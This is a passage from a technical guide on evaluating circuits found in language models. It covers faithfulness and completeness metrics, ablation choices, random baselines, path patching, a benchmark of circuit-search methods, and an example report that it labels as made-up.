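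The first reading seems doubtful in its strongest form, in which the model has several complete and independent routes. In the Pythia experiments, removing a single circuit left at most 0.44% of the answers correct, although other circuits that shared fewer than half their edges did the task well. The same happened with the two circuits in GPT-2 small. A shared core surrounded by partly interchangeable edges would better explain these results, as well as why a majority vote recovers so much.

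A fairly simple experiment could separate the remaining possibilities. Take two circuits that overlap in part, and ablate in the full model the edges that only the first one has, then those that only the second one has, and then both sets together:

| What the extra edges are | Only the first set ablated | Only the second set ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for each other | Works | Works | Fails |
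| Superfluous | Works | Works | Works |
| Needed in the first circuit, superfluous in the second | Fails | Works | Fails |

Neurons a and b would give the first row. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that a model has independent pathways, and does not settle the question.

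## Testing and reporting a pruned circuit

Many different circuits can produce the right answer, so one good score is weak evidence that a search has found the one the model uses. It helps to run five checks, in this order: faithfulness on new prompts, completeness, the spread of scores across prompts, a comparison with random circuits, and the removal of a single reported path. The first three need only four runs per prompt (with the full model intact, only the circuit, only the rest of the model, and nothing).

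### Faithfulness on new prompts

The test should use the original model. If the search froze attention patterns or replaced MLP blocks with transcoders, a good score in the simplified model doesn't show that the circuit works in the original.

The test prompts should also differ from the search prompts in content. For the name task, the private test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses names and objects that appear in neither the training set nor the public test set. A circuit that depends on particular names should do worse on that private set.

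A circuit's faithfulness can be far above or far below 1, the level of the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for sentences that stay ambiguous until a later word. One circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, and one in Gemma scored only 0.07. As the researchers lowered the threshold, faithfulness approached 1, but not steadily. When faithfulness varies like this, a circuit of a particular size can score near 1 by accident, so it is worth testing slightly smaller and larger circuits too.

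### How the ablation changes the score

The score also depends on how the test ablates everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the 26-head name circuit in GPT-2 small again. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%, using mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Other reasonable settings gave different results:

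| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from other sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing two averages | Much higher |

The median was well over 100% with edge ablation and separate token positions. This is awkward because Miller and colleagues think this setting most closely matches the discoverers' claims about the circuit.

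The last row of the table matters because averaging before dividing can give a very different result from averaging after. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%.

There is often no single correct ablation setting. In the compiled transformer that computes the share of x's in a list, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which preserves it because the positions are the same in both inputs. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, and by that standard three search methods looked imperfect. Miller and colleagues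 ran all three methods on edges and compared the results with the circuit required under counterfactual ablation, which all three recovered perfectly.

They recommend choosing a test that matches the claim being made about the circuit. A circuit made of edges should be tested with edge ablation, and one that specifies token positions needs a test that treats each position separately. On the name task, zero ablation suits a circuit meant to cover the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits one meant to cover only the choice between the names. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination of settings, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

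### Completeness and the spread across prompts

The completeness test should use the same ablation settings. A value well above 0 suggests that the search missed a spare route or part of the main one.

A value below 0 is also a warning, because it means removing the circuit does more damage than removing everything. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found something similar in two published GPT-2 small circuits, one for the name task and one for comparing years, when they used counterfactual ablation but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

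Both scores are averages, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. When Miller and colleagues computed the name circuit's faithfulness for each prompt, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values probably come from prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to 0, like the second prompt in the example above. But the wide middle range means that the circuit fails to match the model on many individual prompts, even though it matches on average.

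Scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. A difference like this between prompt types suggests that the model may handle them differently, and that a separate search for each would be better. The median, the quartiles and the scores on the worst prompts describe the spread better than a standard deviation, which a single outlier can dominate.

### Random circuits of equal size

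A faithfulness of 0.8 is impressive if random circuits of the same size score 0, but not if they score 0.7. Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached the required size. Edges drawn independently would mostly be disconnected.

Each comparison used 100 random circuits. A circuit passes if it is significantly more faithful than 90% of random circuits, which at the usual 5% level means being more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The two GPT-2 small circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Two circuits from smaller transformers, one for repeating a pattern and one for documenting Python functions, passed against random circuits with 30% of their model's edges.

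This test is less demanding than it sounds. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges, a random circuit with 90% of all edges has only about a 0.5% chance of including all of them (0.9⁵⁰). Passing is therefore only a minimum requirement, though failing is a serious problem for a circuit.

Shi and colleagues also set three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The tolerance was 10 percentage points.
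- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To see what a useless edge does, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its edges again.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
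| Repeating a pattern, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About half of the edges in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not prove a difference, so a circuit can pass more easily when fewer prompts are used. With ten prompts, a circuit that does worse than the model on eight of them would still pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference. Test reports should therefore include the number of prompts and the measured difference, along with whether the circuit passed.

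These results date from 2024 and concern circuits that researchers found by hand in small models. Later methods can guarantee some properties by construction. For example, Hadad and colleagues' repeated passes always produce a locally minimal circuit.

### Path patching

All of these checks judge a circuit as a whole. To test a claim about particular paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching, which gives every path its own copy of the input. Their two-layer network computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. Unrolled, it becomes

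f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

with one copy of x for each of the four paths. The copies on the paths that supposedly matter receive the original prompt, and all the others receive the counterfactual one. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average error) / (average effect of replacing the whole input)

The error is the distance between the patched and original outputs. It is computed for each prompt before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

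In the four-neuron network, an input of 1 gives an output of 6, and the counterfactual input of 0 gives an output of 0. If the circuit contains only the path through B and D, the patched output is 8, the error is 2, and the proportion explained is 1 − 2/6 = 67%. Adding the path through A and C raises the output to 12 and lowers the proportion explained to 0%. Adding the path through A and D, which contributes −4, returns the proportion to 67%. Adding a genuine path can therefore lower the proportion explained if the path that offsets it is missing.

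The unrolled graph has one copy of the input for each path, which means 10¹⁷ copies for the heads and blocks of GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues left out path-level tests because this often makes them infeasible. However, the amount of computation depends on which paths are in the set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input for all paths outside the set, so the software can compute a repeated term once and store it. If the set contains every path that a list of edges can form, each unit needs only two values, one for the circuit and one for the counterfactual input, and the test is the same as edge-level evaluation with counterfactual ablation. Testing a single path is also fast, since only the units on that path need recomputing. A long, irregular list of paths can require an unmanageable amount of computation, because one unit may need a different value for each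 route that leads on from it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to revise an explanation. They studied a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, in which two heads continue repeated patterns, such as completing "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" appeared earlier. In the usual account, a later head finds the right continuation through a first-layer head's mark, as in the "Mr Brown" example. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect. The researchers then added several groups of paths:

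| Paths in the explanation | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 28.2% |
| Plus first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Plus matches of several tokens in a row | 55.2% |
| Plus a tendency to repeat certain words whatever comes before them | 73.5% |

They found the last addition by checking which words the patched model predicted worse than the original did. A low score is therefore more useful when reported with the prompts or words that caused it.

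Path patching tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, so it doesn't replace the completeness test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical units. Any set that contains a majority of the units explains 100% of the behaviour, even if it leaves out the rest.

### Removing a single path

To test whether one reported path is necessary, we can give only that path the counterfactual input and leave every other path as it was, as the counterfactual version of Brunello and colleagues' method does. The path's edges stay in place for all other paths that use them.

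Removing an edge can give a very different answer from removing a path. In the four-neuron network, removing only the path through B and D changes the output by 8, from 6 to −2. Removing that path's first edge, input → B, changes the output by only 4, because the edge also carries input → B → output and input → B → C → output, worth −2 each. Removing its last edge, D → output, changes the output by only 2, because that edge also carries the path straight from the input to D, worth −2, and the path through A and D, worth −4.

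If removing the path hardly changes the output, the path fails the test. Its neurons may still matter through other paths, or a backup path may have taken over, but the diagram shouldn't show this path as the one that carries the behaviour. A large change is convincing only if removing other paths of the same length has less effect. In the skill-path experiments on GPT-2 small, removing 50 random paths together changed about half of the predictions.

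### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark to compare search methods rather than individual circuits. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks: choosing a name, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

A method usually submits a score for every edge. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and computes the faithfulness f of each circuit, replacing the discarded edges with counterfactual values. If k is the share of edges kept, then

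CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1. The benchmark approximates both by connecting the measured points with straight lines.

Half of the area belongs to circuits with more than half of the edges, so small circuits have little influence on CMD. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 1% of the edges and 1 from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, which is as good as the best score on GPT-2 small. Yet it would have failed to find a working circuit of 325 edges, which is 1% of the 32,491 that Hanna and colleagues count in that model. The faithfulness curve itself is more useful than CMD to anyone who needs a circuit small enough to read.

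*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding units that work against the right answer. These units rank high by absolute score, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is fair for small circuits, but in larger ones, leaving these units out makes the circuit outperform the model, which also raises CMD.

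*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives newer results on the private test set. These are the best scores, including the original baselines:

| Task | Model | Lowest CMD | Highest CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 small | 0.02 (several) | 2.43 (ensemble) |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 (EAP-IG on activations, edge selection) | 1.88 (ensembles) |
| | Gemma 2 | 0.03 (EAP-IG on activations) | 3.20 (EAP-IG) |
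| | Llama 3.1 | 0.01 (several) | 2.39 (edge selection) |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 | 0.00 (both EAP-IG versions) | 1.04 (edge selection) |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.04 (ensemble) | 1.19 (ensemble) |
| | Gemma 2 | 0.06 (EAP-IG) | 1.71 (whole units) |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.09 (attribution patching) | 1.87 (whole units) |
| Science, easy | Gemma 2 | 0.03 (edge selection) | 1.70 (EAP-IG on activations) |
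| | Llama 3.1 | 0.11 (attribution patching, EAP-IG) | 1.04 (EAP-IG) |
| Science, hard | Llama 3.1 | 0.18 (attribution patching) | 0.98 (EAP-IG) |

The best ensemble averages the scores of three attribution methods and Edge Pruning, which itself starts from attribution scores. "Edge selection" combines integer programming with a reserved share of positive edges. It also rescores edges on resampled prompts and drops those whose sign keeps changing. "Whole units" applies integrated gradients to units instead of edges.

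No method is best on every model and task. The ensembles have results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. The edge selection entry is strong elsewhere but had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama 3.1. The whole-unit method has the highest CPR on that task but a CMD of 0.33, so its circuits favour the right answer without matching the model's behaviour. The comparison also leaves out running time.

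In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They tested only Llama 3.1 and only CMD, and RelP came first on three tasks and second on two. They compared it with the benchmark's original baselines but not with later entries.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The score for this model is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above one from outside it. EAP-IG on activations reached 0.81, while patching every edge exactly reached 0.28, below the 0.44 from assigning scores at random. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it still tests each edge in isolation.

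The benchmark doesn't test whether a method finds the right paths, because it accepts only scores for edges or units. Suppose a neuron m receives edges from a and b and sends edges to c and d. One method might report the paths a → m → c and b → m → d, and another a → m → d and b → m → c. Both reports contain the same four edges, so the benchmark scores them the same. Its edges also run between heads and whole MLP blocks, so a good score doesn't show that a method ranks individual neurons correctly.

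### A filled-in report

The following report, with made-up numbers, describes an invented circuit for choosing a verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". It shows how much detail a reader needs to repeat and judge the search.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and metric | Llama 3.1 8B; logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one |
| Unit | One MLP neuron at one token position; attention heads stay intact |
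| Candidate graph | 458,752 neurons at each of 6 positions, or 2.75 million units |
| Score | RelP, averaged over 300 pairs of sentences |
| Baseline | The neuron's activation on the sentence with the other form of the noun |
| Pruning rule and value | Top 200 neurons by absolute score, then the top 2,000 edges between them |
| Hand exclusions | 12 neurons that appear in the circuits for all tasks; faithfulness with them included is 0.93 |
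| Size after removing disconnected parts | 188 neurons, 1,940 edges |
| Test | 200 pairs with new nouns; mean ablation of edges, with token positions kept apart |
| Faithfulness | (2.9 − 0.2) / (3.2 − 0.2) = 0.90 |
| Spread across prompts | Middle half from 0.74 to 1.08; lowest −0.10 |
| Completeness | (1.1 − 0.2) / (3.2 − 0.2) = 0.30 |
| Random circuits of equal size | Best of 100: 0.08 |
| Agreement over repeated runs | Average edge overlap of 0.62 over 10 resampled sets of prompts; edges found in at least 6 runs have a faithfulness of 0.88 |
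| Share of total influence | Paths in the circuit add up to 2.1, all paths to 2.8, so 75% |
| Path shown in the diagram | Removing it alone lowers the metric from 3.2 to 2.8 |

This circuit's main weakness is its completeness of 0.30. With the circuit ablated, the model keeps almost a third of its preference for the right verb, so the search has probably missed another route. The path in the diagram has a real but minor effect, since removing it accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.0 difference between the full model and the fully ablated one.
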